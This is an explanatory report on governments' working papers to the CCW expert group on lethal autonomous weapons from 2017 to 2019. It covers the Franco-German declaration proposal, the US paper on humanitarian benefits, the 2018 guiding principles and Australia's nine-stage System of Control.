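# National working papers to the CCW expert group on autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2019

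## The expert group and the Franco-German proposal of 2017

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. In 2017 the talks moved into a formal expert group, and over the next two years many governments sent it working papers setting out their positions. Some papers offered definitions, while others described national practice or proposed new instruments. The group's work led to eleven guiding principles, which the parties to the CCW adopted in November 2019.

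### The CCW and its expert group

The CCW restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its main text is a framework, and the restrictions are in separate protocols, which the parties can add to when a new weapon appears. Evans (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*, lists five protocols, which cover non-detectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Opponents of autonomous weapons cite the 1995 laser protocol as their precedent because it banned a weapon pre-emptively.

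The convention had 125 parties in November 2017, according to Diva International's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to Meet* (2017). They decide by consensus, so one state can block a new protocol, a mandate to negotiate one, or a sentence in a report. After the expert group's first session, Acheson (2017), in *These are the droids we're looking for*, complained that most states were ready to act but could not because a minority opposed it. China defended the consensus rule during that session, arguing that a treaty made elsewhere without the "major players" would be "meaningless".

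The parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held three such meetings, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of civil society groups that seeks a ban, counted 87 states at the first meeting, 90 at the second and 94 at the third. According to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, no state at the early talks said it was pursuing fully autonomous weapons, and only Israel and the United States explicitly kept the option open.

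In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference of the CCW replaced the informal meetings with an "open-ended" Group of Governmental Experts, which in UN usage means a group open to every party. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" concerning emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems, so it could recommend a negotiation but had no authority to conduct one.

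The conference gave the group ten meeting days in 2017 and an Indian chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. The group lost half of that time when the CCW's president cancelled the first session because parties had not paid their dues (Wareham, 2018, *Report on Activities*). Brazil, which later became one of the most active speakers, owed the largest share and had paid nothing since 2010. It settled its debt later that year, and the group met for the first time from 13 to 17 November, with 86 countries present.

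A working paper is a numbered document that a government submits to such a group. Wareham notes that only states may submit them, so campaigners and companies have to either speak from the floor or persuade a government to submit one. A paper can give every delegation exact wording to support or attack. It states the submitting government's position and is not binding. Its wording enters the group's report only if no delegation objects.

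### The papers of November 2017

The group received nine papers from states and a "food-for-thought" paper from the chair. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the state papers by number and title. Russia and the United States contributed for the first time. Much of the material dealt with the basic questions of what an autonomous weapon is and how existing law applies to it.

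The Netherlands (WP.2) offered a working definition, quoted in Teicher (2017), *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*. It covers a weapon that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria without human intervention, after a human has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once launched. The Dutch delegation argued from this that control in the "wider loop" of planning and deployment could be enough, and that weapons under such control needed no ban. Brazil replied that the wider loop helps to establish who is responsible, but that whether a weapon can comply with the law depends on control in the "inner loop", where the weapon selects its target.

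Belgium's paper (WP.3) was also a step "towards a definition". In the debate, its delegation described a much narrower class of weapons, which would identify targets without any human supervision and could program themselves. The United States submitted papers on autonomy in weapon systems (WP.6) and on the characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons (WP.7). The second title matches its delegation's statement that states could not yet define these weapons but could develop a common understanding of their characteristics. Russia's paper (WP.8) had the same title as the Dutch one, an "examination of various dimensions" of the technology, but the Russian delegation dismissed the proposed working definitions as "theoretical, contemplative, and incomplete".

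Two papers started from the law. The Netherlands and Switzerland wrote jointly on weapons reviews (WP.5), the legal checks that a state carries out before it uses a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to conduct these reviews. In its own paper (WP.9), Switzerland proposed a "compliance-based" approach. Its delegation explained that the group would examine systems with increasing autonomy against existing law and look for practical ways to ensure that they comply.

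The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of more than 100 mostly developing states, submitted general principles (WP.10). Venezuela, speaking for the movement, called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. France and Germany (WP.4) also wanted the group to produce an outcome, but one that was not legally binding.

### What France and Germany proposed

The Franco-German paper is headed "For consideration by the Group of Governmental Experts". France and Germany argued for it on 15 November, in a debate that Acheson (2017) summarises in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* They called a prohibition premature and preferred a political declaration, which could be accompanied by a code of conduct and a body of technical experts within the CCW.

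A political declaration is a joint statement of commitments that carries political weight but no legal force. According to Evans, this one would have affirmed the parties' wish to keep human control over lethal force. The chair's summary of the next session, in April 2018, as quoted in Kayser and Beck's *Crunch Time* (2018), describes a declaration of "important principles", including the necessity of human control and the importance of human accountability, with elements of transparency and technology review.

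States were close to agreeing on both principles. Acheson reports that every state in the November debate accepted that some human control over weapons and the use of force was necessary, but that they disagreed about the nature of that control and the functions it should cover. France said that humans must keep the ability to make the final decision on lethal force. It also limited the term "lethal autonomous weapons" to systems with no human supervision after activation and, with Germany and Russia, wanted a definition to cover only future systems. A declaration based on the French reading might therefore have changed nothing about any weapon then in service. Brazil and Egypt would not exempt existing technology.

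Accountability raised a similar difficulty, because delegations could agree that humans are answerable for the use of a weapon but disagree about which humans. The Netherlands thought it was enough to hold commanders responsible. Argentina doubted that commanders could understand the programming well enough to be criminally liable, and warned that responsibility would then become diffuse. A sentence affirming human accountability would have ruled out blaming the machine, but it would not have settled this disagreement.

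The code of conduct would have taken the commitments further. Belgium and Spain, which supported the plan, suggested that the declaration could lead to a draft code. France and Germany described the code as politically binding, meaning that a state that broke it would face criticism from other governments but no legal claim. The Nobel Women's Initiative, a campaigning organisation, thought such an instrument worse than useless because it might legitimise research towards fully autonomous weapons.

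France and Germany joined Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland in supporting weapons reviews and more openness about them. Reviews are national procedures, so two governments can examine similar weapons and reach different results without either knowing why. Exchanging methods would help with that, but it would not settle what a review should require. *Evaluating 'meaningful human control' in weapon review processes* (2017), by Article 36, a campaigning organisation named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, made this objection. It argued that reviewers could not effectively assess new weapons for human control without a specific legal obligation to ensure it. Another group, Mines Action Canada, asked how a review could ensure that a system would behave lawfully if it went on learning afterwards.

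The committee of technical experts was the most novel part of the plan. Latvia and Poland supported the committee and wanted it to report to the expert group and keep up with the technology. Cuba and Brazil objected to its limited membership. Their objection was reasonable, because delegations still disagreed over whether autonomous weapons already existed, and a small committee's finding on that point could have shaped the scope of any later rule before most parties had a say.

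The case for putting a declaration before a treaty rested mainly on timing. France and Germany held that a prohibition was premature, but Germany was also among the states that said the group could not wait to resolve every complexity before acting. A declaration was consistent with both positions, since governments can affirm a principle without the precise definition that a prohibition requires. Switzerland argued that a declaration was achievable, could provide momentum, and could spell out both the characteristics of the weapons and a commitment to a certain level of human control. Egypt disputed the need for a prior definition, saying that states had begun work on the ban on blinding lasers without one and that the lack of one was no reason to delay.

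Domestic politics probably mattered too. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, a commentary from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), says the German government had to reconcile the public's dislike of military projects, its own wish to lead in civilian AI research, and its desire for a common position with France, which would not support a full ban. It concludes that Germany took a position "aimed at pleasing everyone". This is an outside interpretation written after the August 2018 session, and it draws partly on a 2018 coalition agreement, later than the paper, in which Germany's governing parties called for a worldwide ban on weapons "devoid of human control".

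A declaration was procedurally no easier to adopt than a mandate for a treaty, because both required consensus among the CCW's parties. The plan's chances depended on whether states that rejected a treaty would find the declaration's content easier to accept.

### How other states responded

On 16 November, delegations gave their views on how to proceed. *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson 2017) lists Belgium, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland as supporting a political declaration, though they differed on its content and purpose. Wareham adds the European Union to the supporters of the Franco-German plan.

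Some of this support was weaker than the list suggests. According to Acheson, Latvia was also among the states that did not yet want tangible outcomes, and it warned against taking action before knowing what the action was about. Japan, which is not on the list, called the Franco-German paper "persuasive and valuable" on the Wednesday, then asked for more discussion on the Thursday.

Argentina, Brazil and Chile wanted a legally binding instrument but would each accept a declaration as a step towards one, on certain conditions. Argentina said that the spirit of the declaration must be the starting point for a treaty. Chile said that the declaration should include a commitment to establish a preventative moratorium. Brazil was open to a declaration that helped to achieve a definition and a commitment to apply international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. By August 2018 Brazil and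 Chile had joined Austria in proposing that the parties open negotiations on a treaty.

The Non-Aligned Movement held that no voluntary measure could substitute for a legally binding instrument. Algeria reversed the Franco-German order, arguing that a protocol prohibiting the weapons should come first and that other mechanisms could follow. Panama thought that a declaration or code would leave gaps. Zambia had reservations about the substance and did not want to enter a process that reached no conclusion.

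China, Russia and the United States opposed the declaration for different reasons. The United States said it did not support developing one at this time. Russia rejected any concrete output, even an interim one, and specifically a political declaration; it wanted the process to advance in "little steps". China's position was less clear. It preferred "fundamental solutions" to "interim placebos", which sounds like an argument for a treaty, but it also argued that delegations did not yet know what they were talking about, with some discussing unicorns and others zebras and donkeys. Wareham also counts Israel and the United Kingdom among the strong opponents of discussing even politically binding measures.

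Teicher, an adviser to the ICT4Peace Foundation, concluded the month after the session that a declaration was no longer likely in a consensus forum because the United States, Russia and others believed it was too early to negotiate. That fits the positions above. The majority that wanted action disagreed about the instrument, but Russia could have blocked even a united majority.

Supporters of a treaty also worried that the declaration would end the talks instead of leading to a treaty. According to the ECFR commentary, Frank Sauer, a researcher who attended the talks with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said after the August 2018 session that the proposal was a good first step, but that some countries might join it in order to end the talks there. A government that opposed a treaty could sign the declaration, point to it as proof that the CCW had dealt with the problem,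 and then withhold consensus from anything further.

France and Germany's position in November met this worry only in part. Calling a prohibition premature left room for one later, but in Acheson's account neither delegation named a date or a condition for moving on. Belgium, a supporter, gave the most direct reply in 2018, when it said that the Franco-German options did not exclude other political or legal ones "when the debate has matured", as Kayser and Beck report. Bulgaria likewise called the declaration an interim step towards more tangible outcomes. These statements of intent were sincere enough, but they offered no protection against a state that did not share the intent, since the consensus rule would also give that state a say in when the debate had matured. Argentina's condition, that the text itself should point towards a treaty, was the better safeguard, though it would have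 made the text still less acceptable to Russia and the United States. The matter was never tested in the CCW. French, German and dozens of other foreign ministers endorsed a declaration outside it in September 2019, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Ban Treaty Only Credible Solution* (2019) records.

### The report of the 2017 session

On 16 November, Gill, the chair, circulated a first draft of the group's report. Brazil told him that the draft left out the majority's support for a legally binding instrument and the proposal for a political declaration. Egypt, France and Italy asked for wording that welcomed states' proposals more warmly. Gill answered that he did not want to refer to specific documents.

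States also disagreed about what the group could affirm about the weapons themselves. China wanted to delete the paragraph on international humanitarian law, arguing that the law might prohibit the weapons and that there was no consensus on the draft's framing. Switzerland replied that the paragraph did not legitimise any weapon and that removing it would raise doubts about whether the law applied to some weapons. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and several other states supported Switzerland. Two drafts also included a claim that civilian industry was driving the technology, until states that objected had it removed.

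The group adopted its report on 17 November. It concluded that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including any lethal autonomous weapons that states might develop and use, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* (2017). The group also concluded that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict, and that its own work should not hamper civilian research, a point that suited governments with large technology industries. The parties to the CCW accepted the group's recommendation to continue and, on 24 November, gave it ten more days in 2018 under the same mandate.

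Wareham reports that delegations negotiated hardest over the passage that set the work for those ten days. It named three subjects: the characteristics of the weapons, the interaction between humans and machines, and possible options for addressing the humanitarian and security challenges. When considering the options, the group was to take into account "past, present and future proposals" without prejudging the outcome. That phrase covered both the Franco-German declaration and the Non-Aligned Movement's treaty, and none of the conclusions that Wareham and Digital Watch report mentions either by name.

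## The US paper on humanitarian benefits and the ten principles of 2018

The expert group met in April and August 2018 and agreed ten "possible guiding principles" by the end of the year. One of them says that states should consider how autonomous technology could help to uphold the law. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the April session, argues for this in detail.

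The argument starts from the fact that civilians die in war even when nobody breaks the law. Commanders have military as well as legal reasons to prevent these deaths, since indiscriminate fire wastes scarce resources. The United States reasoned that more precise weapons serve both military and legal aims, and it listed five ways autonomy could reduce harm to civilians.

### Five ways to reduce civilian harm

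The United States favoured mechanisms that make weapons destroy or deactivate themselves, because a weapon that misses its target or remains after it is no longer needed can still kill someone. A 1907 treaty on naval mines already contained this idea. As one example, the United States cited work by US Army engineers on .50-calibre ammunition that would break apart after a certain distance. It also cited a Defense Department policy that an autonomous weapon should stop or seek human input if it cannot finish an attack in the time its operator intended.

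Commanders also harm civilians because they do not know that civilians are there. AI could help by sorting through more data than people have time to examine. The paper's example is Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that uses AI to pick out objects of interest in surveillance video. Analysts could then search more footage and spend more time on questions that need judgment. The United States thought this could make commanders more aware of civilians, hospitals and cultural property near a target.

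Before a strike, planners estimate what a weapon will do to its surroundings. US planners already had software that made these estimates in minutes, a task that once took hours or days. Better models could help them choose a weapon, an aim point and an angle of attack that put fewer civilians at risk without giving up military advantage.

The longest part of the paper covers automating the identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets. Its "famous case study" is the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply line in the Vietnam War. US aircraft attacked the bridge over seven years, with hundreds of sorties and bombs, but failed to destroy it until they used a handful of newly developed laser-guided bombs.

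Guided bombs put people living nearby in less danger because fewer of them miss. If each bomb has a probability *p* of hitting, an attacker needs on average 1/*p* bombs to score one hit. For example, if an unguided bomb hits 1 per cent of the time and a guided one 50 per cent, the attacker needs on average 100 unguided bombs, 99 of which miss, or two guided bombs, one of which misses. The United States added that an accurate weapon can carry a smaller warhead, which does less damage around the target.

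The last argument is about self-defence. Soldiers under fire have little time to take precautions, which puts nearby civilians at greater risk. The Boomerang system uses microphones and computers to locate the source of gunfire in less than a second, which makes soldiers less likely to shoot at the wrong place. Robots can scout ahead of a patrol, and automatic guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells give commanders time to consider their response.

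The United States concluded that states should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" the technology.

### What the examples show about machines that choose targets

The Thanh Hoa bridge is good evidence for precision but weak evidence for autonomy. People chose the bridge as the target, and a laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot that someone marks with a laser. Precision does not prevent an attack on a wrongly identified building, and because the identity of the bridge was never in doubt, the case does not show whether a machine can tell a military objective from a civilian one.

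*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) later distinguished three uses of autonomy: to strike a target that a person intends to hit, to inform a person's decision, and to select targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. Critics object mainly to machines that select targets, and few of the 2018 examples do so. Maven and the planning software inform people, while most of the guided munitions strike targets that people have chosen.

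The clearest exceptions are the automatic guns that engage incoming rockets and the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find and attack armoured vehicles. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes a similar weapon, an anti-tank artillery system whose operator selects only the target area. Its munitions scan an area 200 metres across and self-destruct if they find no target. The system had been in service for fifteen years and passed legal reviews in two states.

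These weapons show that governments already consider it lawful for machines to select some targets. But tanks and rockets look and behave unlike most civilian objects. Combatants are harder to identify when armed groups hide among the population. The US paper describes commanders mistaking civilians for combatants for this reason, but none of its examples shows a machine making fewer such mistakes.

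The paper also has no figures comparing civilian casualties with and without autonomous functions. In its footnotes, it cites manufacturers' websites for several claims about performance. It treats the number of attacks as fixed, but if precise weapons make attacks easier to order, total harm could rise even though each attack causes less. Delegations in 2018 listed a lower threshold for using force among the risks.

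Project Maven was already controversial when the United States cited it. In March 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote to Google about the company's involvement, as Wareham records. Maven has since become a targeting system supplied by Palantir. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek (November 2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to press accounts citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India (September 2026) reports in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so Maven's role in the strike remains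 unclear. If the intelligence was out of date, the case shows a limit of the 2018 argument, because faster analysis helps civilians only if the information is current.

Critics in 2018 doubted the argument on other grounds. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2018) told the group in August that there was "absolutely no evidence" that the technology would be able to comply with humanitarian law. That claim is too sweeping for the anti-tank munitions, but fair for weapons that would have to recognise civilians. Acheson (2018) questioned in *Effectuating our intention* whether engineering and testing could ever make the software reliable enough.

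In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), a paper for the April session, the International Committee of the Red Cross accepted that precision and reliability might lead to better respect for the law, depending on a weapon's design and use. It also reported the view that how a person dies matters as well as whether they die, and that leaving the decision to a machine undermines human dignity, including that of combatants. Better technology would not remove this objection. The concern is most acute for weapons that target people, and the US evidence does little to answer it because it is mostly about objects.

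### The papers of August 2018

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the August session, replies to several of these criticisms. The United States argued that a machine does not have to make legal assessments itself. A commander can confine a weapon to an area that is a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, or program it to attack only sources of signals that civilian objects generally do not emit. The machine then carries out a human intention, and the people who use it remain responsible. The United States added that if a technology protects civilians, using it is likely to be more ethical than not using it.

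This is a reasonable defence of the weapons that already existed, though it does not answer the dignity objection. It also narrows the claim, because in both examples the protection of civilians depends on the commander's knowledge of the area or the signal, and fails if that knowledge is wrong.

The August paper also addresses the dispute over whether to require "meaningful human control", as many delegations wanted, or "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the United States preferred. The United States gave the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises little judgment, pressing a button by reflex to approve each strike the system recommends. Conversely, automation can free an operator from basic tasks and leave more time to understand the situation. The distinction is useful, but "appropriate" sets no minimum, and the United States said openly that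 the term was flexible. It also opposed new international standards, arguing that technology would soon make them obsolete, and recommended that states share their practices and conduct their own reviews.

Austria, Brazil and Chile instead proposed that the CCW's parties give the group a mandate "to negotiate a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions", meaning the selection and engagement of targets. The proposal did not define meaningful control, which would have been a matter for the negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2018) supported the plan and wanted talks to begin in 2019. Germany suggested that the group keep its existing mandate but focus on agreeing options for an "Outcome Document".

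Both suggestions were dropped on the last night of the session. Acheson's *Mind the downward spiral* (2018) names Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as the states that blocked anything beyond further discussion. The same five repeatedly asked to explore the "benefits" of the weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty* (2018). A state that thinks the benefits are still unknown has a reason to call any rule premature. In its statement of 9 April, which Arms Control Today published, the US delegation had already said that views of new technologies change as people find uses for them, and that it "therefore" did not support negotiating either a political or a legally binding document.

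### The ten possible principles

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists several drafts of the chair's conclusions, dated between 29 August and 1 September. Acheson reports that few delegations seemed to expect a negotiation over principles, and that the delegations finished after one in the morning. The group affirmed the ten principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

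Three tests help to trace each principle's origin: whether a possible source predates it, whether the wording matches, and whether a government has confirmed the link. The table gives the closest earlier text or debate for each principle.

| | Principle, in short | Closest earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones | The group's 2017 report |
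| (b) | Humans retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines | ICRC paper, April 2018 |
| (c) | States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control | The 2017 report and the April 2018 debate |
| (d) | States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I |
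| (e) | States should consider security against hacking, and the risks of proliferation and acquisition by terrorists | The April 2018 debate |
| (f) | Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, testing and deployment | None clear |
| (g) | States should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with the law | United States paper, April 2018 |
| (h) | Policy measures should not anthropomorphise the technology | The April 2018 debate |
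| (i) | CCW discussions and measures should not hamper peaceful uses | The 2017 report |
| (j) | The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue | The group's mandate |

The evidence is strongest for the principles that repeat older texts. Principle (a) repeats almost word for word the 2017 conclusion that Digital Watch reports, and (i) changes "civilian research and development" to "peaceful uses". Principle (d) takes its wording from Article 36 of the 1977 protocol, as the United States confirmed in 2020. Argentina and Australia submitted papers on weapons reviews in 2018, which may have kept the subject on the agenda, but the wording already existed. The opening words of (d), "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", made it acceptable to the United States, which is not a party to the protocol. Principle (j) echoes the reference to the convention's "objectives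 and purposes" in the group's mandate.

The wording of principle (b) appears to come from the ICRC, which had written in April that responsibility "cannot be transferred to inanimate machines". The principle's second sentence, about the weapon's whole life cycle, matches a slide by the chair that set out the stages at which humans interact with a weapon. France and Germany had also wanted to affirm human accountability, so the principle probably had several sources.

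Two apparent links between the principles and the US paper of August are weaker than they seem, because both subjects had already come up in April. The paper's passage on protecting weapons against tampering resembles (e), but the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), on the April session, already mentions hacking, spoofing and proliferation. The United States also wrote in August that machines "are not intervening moral agents", and used the same phrase in 2020 to explain (h), the principle against anthropomorphism. But delegates had asked in April whether it was right to speak of machines making decisions at all. The US paper may have sharpened (h), but it did not introduce the subject.

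The case that a single national paper influenced the principles is strongest for principle (g). The United States had written in April that any discussion of options "must involve consideration of how these technologies can be used" to protect civilians, and the principle likewise begins "Consideration should be given to the use of emerging technologies". But other speakers made similar points that month, including two experts on the chair's panel, and the April summary attributes the interest in benefits to "delegations" in general. By 30 August the chair's draft referred to possible benefits for upholding compliance with the law. Australia asked for more detail, while several governments wanted to delete every such reference. On the last night Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused to accept principles that mentioned "benefits".

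The final text does not contain the word. It requires states only to consider a use of the technology, and a government can consider that use and still reject it. The United States has since read more into the principle. Its *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020) said that autonomy can make weapons more precise and that the group had "reflected this insight" in the principle, by then lettered (h) because the parties had added another in 2019. The US commentary of the same month repeats the five ways under that principle and cites the 2018 paper. These statements confirm that the United States regarded the principle as its own argument. They are weaker evidence of how the other delegations understood it, because they were made two years later by the government with the most interest in the claim.

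The United States added its conclusion against stigma and bans, which is not in the principles themselves, to its commentary on the principle about peaceful uses. It began that commentary with "Technology should not be stigmatized" and went on to defend military applications as well.

The Franco-German declaration had less success. Its principle of human accountability is in (b), but its principle of human control is missing. The word "control" appears in the ten principles only in (c), as part of "command and control", a military term for the chain of command. A requirement of human control could hardly have won consensus in the week the United States called the focus on that term "misplaced". Paragraph 28 of the United Nations report mentions the declaration only as one option, alongside a treaty, further work on existing legal obligations, and the view that no new legal measures were needed.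 The group recommended none of these and asked for ten more days of meetings in 2019.

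## Australia's "System of Control" and the eleventh principle of 2019

The expert group met twice in 2019, from 25 to 29 March and on 20 and 21 August. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, count seven formal days and three informal ones. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a diplomat from North Macedonia, succeeded Gill as chair. According to ICT4Peace (2019), the March session opened with a message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who wanted international law to prohibit machines that can take lives without human involvement.

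Delegations disagreed about the human role from the first morning, when one proposal would have shortened the discussion of it and other delegations wanted more time, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). Gjorgjinski asked states how people control existing weapons with autonomous functions "over different stages of their life cycle". Australia's working paper, "Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems", dealt with this question in detail.

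Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists five other state papers from March. Russia argued that autonomous weapons could reduce unintended strikes on civilians and that existing law limited such weapons sufficiently. Japan held that fully autonomous lethal weapons do not allow meaningful human control. Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg submitted a "food for thought" paper, Argentina circulated a questionnaire on weapons reviews, and the United States wrote about applying humanitarian law to autonomous functions.

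### Nine stages of control

In 2018 Australia submitted a paper on how it reviews new weapons. Its 2019 paper described that review as one part of a longer sequence that runs from a weapon's design to its use and, as quoted by Digital Watch, "incrementally builds upon itself".

In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Sanders (2024), a former legal officer in the Australian Army, explains the reasoning behind the system by comparing it with the controls on a soldier's rifle. A government decides to buy the rifle, testers confirm that it works, lawyers confirm that its expected use is legal, and instructors train the soldier. Orders then limit when the soldier may fire. Australia argued that people control autonomous weapons through a similar series of decisions, so a person does not necessarily have to direct the weapon when it strikes.

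*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) lists the nine stages. The table applies them to a hypothetical gun that detects and shoots down rockets fired at a base. The stage names are Australia's, while the checks and consequences illustrate how each stage could work.

| Stage | Who acts, and what they check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | The government decides whether it wants such a gun and what law applies | The military does not acquire it |
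| 2. Design and development | Engineers build in limits, such as firing only at objects that move like rockets | They redesign the gun |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Testers measure its errors, and lawyers decide whether its use would be legal | The military rejects the gun or restricts its use |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The military accepts the gun into service and certifies its crews | The crew may not operate it |
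| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Planners decide whether the gun suits the mission | They choose another weapon |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Commanders set where, when and at what the gun may fire | They do not allow automatic fire |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | The crew trains for the particular mission | The crew does not deploy |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Commanders apply the rules of engagement | They withhold permission to switch the gun on |
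| 9. After-action evaluation | Investigators compare what happened with what planners expected | The military changes the design, training or orders |

The legal review in the third stage can approve a weapon for some circumstances only. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon "in some or all circumstances", so lawyers could approve the gun for a remote base and forbid it near an airport. Commanders would then apply that restriction in the later stages. In an older CCW paper, Australia described rules of engagement as directions to commanders that set out the circumstances and limits of armed force and also take account of government policy.

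The stages can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. If tests show that the gun sometimes mistakes a light aircraft for a rocket, and engineers cannot remove the fault, a commander can close the airspace or keep the gun switched off when aircraft are nearby. This works only if the commander knows what the testers found. According to Sanders, decades may pass between the first plans for a weapon and its use, so the people at one end of the sequence may never meet those at the other.

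### Why Australia thought a ban premature

In its statement to the *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* in late 2018, Australia said that the group should encourage an open discussion of the benefits and challenges of autonomy in weapons. The System of Control was its main contribution to that discussion. Australia reasoned that humanitarian law already governs every use of force and that the nine stages put this law into practice. On this reasoning, a weapon that passed every check would be lawful, even if nobody approved its individual targets. Devitt and Copeland quote Australia's 2019 conclusion that a ban was unnecessary "at this time", provided that states met their existing legal duties.

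The condition is the weak point because Australia described its own procedures, which do not show that other states have similar ones or follow them. A ban would also depend on states obeying it, but other governments can recognise a breach of a clear prohibition more easily than a careless weapons review. In 2015 an Australian Senate committee said it was "not convinced" that existing law should be the only control on these weapons, and recommended that the government support international efforts to regulate them.

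In *Australia Out of the Loop*, a report for the campaign group SafeGround, Caldwell (2020) accused the government of contradicting itself. A defence official had told the Senate in October 2019 that all Australian weapons were and would remain lawful. Caldwell argued that a fully autonomous weapon could never pass an honest review, so Australia had no reason not to rule such weapons out. But this assumes the point in dispute, since two states had already approved anti-tank munitions that find their own targets. Her argument is stronger for weapons that would have to recognise people. She wrote that a machine could learn to treat anyone carrying a gun as a combatant, and then fire on a child who had picked one up.

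### How much control is enough?

A military can learn from a list of procedures when to check a weapon, but not what result to accept. Sanders regards this as the main gap. Testers can count how often a bullet hits a target at a given distance. With an autonomous weapon, they must also check whether its software recognises the right objects and whether it will abort an attack when something else enters the danger area. Someone must then decide how many errors are acceptable, which is a policy decision as well as a technical one.

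Sanders reports on a conference at the University of Queensland, five years after Australia presented the framework, where people from the Australian government, universities and the defence industry agreed that it needed more detail. They found the framework useful but wanted Australia to specify the standards for the machine, how the checks at different stages fit together, and which legal decisions a machine must not make.

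She also points out that the system largely describes how modern militaries already buy and use weapons. That makes it easy to adopt, but a military could do so without examining any of the problems that autonomy creates.

Australia could fairly reply that no single standard suits both a gun defending a warship and a drone searching a city. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued that a single definition of human control for all weapons ends up either too strict or, like the Dutch "wider loop", too permissive. Australia's stages allow different limits for different weapons, but they are also too permissive if a state can set those limits as loosely as it likes.

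### What earlier checks cannot predict

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper for the August session, explains why testing alone is not enough. Drawing on a 2018 meeting of technical experts, it distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular situation). A weapon that does well in thousands of tests can still behave unexpectedly in a street unlike any the testers tried.

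Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable because its surroundings trigger the attack, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, adds a second kind of unpredictability because users often cannot tell how the system reached its answer. The ICRC noted that image-recognition systems do not understand context and make mistakes that a person never would.

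The ICRC accepted that limits on a weapon's task, area, surroundings and operating time make the consequences more predictable. Australia's sixth stage could impose such limits. But they reduce uncertainty without removing it, and the ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with the law except in "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". It regarded human supervision and the ability to switch a weapon off as absolute minimum requirements. A supervisor needs to understand the situation, time to act and a working means of intervening, and even then people tend to trust machines too readily.

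Some delegations disputed the need for supervision. Gjorgjinski's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) reports their observation that many existing weapons do not allow it and that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. This is true of an artillery shell, but a shell lands within minutes, before the commander's information has had much time to go out of date. If a weapon searches for hours, that information has much longer to go out of date. Other delegations made this point when they said that human judgement must come reasonably close in time to the attack.

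Sanders suggests a better answer on Australia's behalf. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and both can change with time and place. Programmers or commanders could therefore stop a weapon from attacking wherever nobody can adequately assess the harm and advantage. A fixed boundary on a map would be a fairly simple way to do this. A rule against firing when civilians are nearby would be much harder to apply, because the weapon would first have to recognise civilians, and whether it can do so is in doubt.

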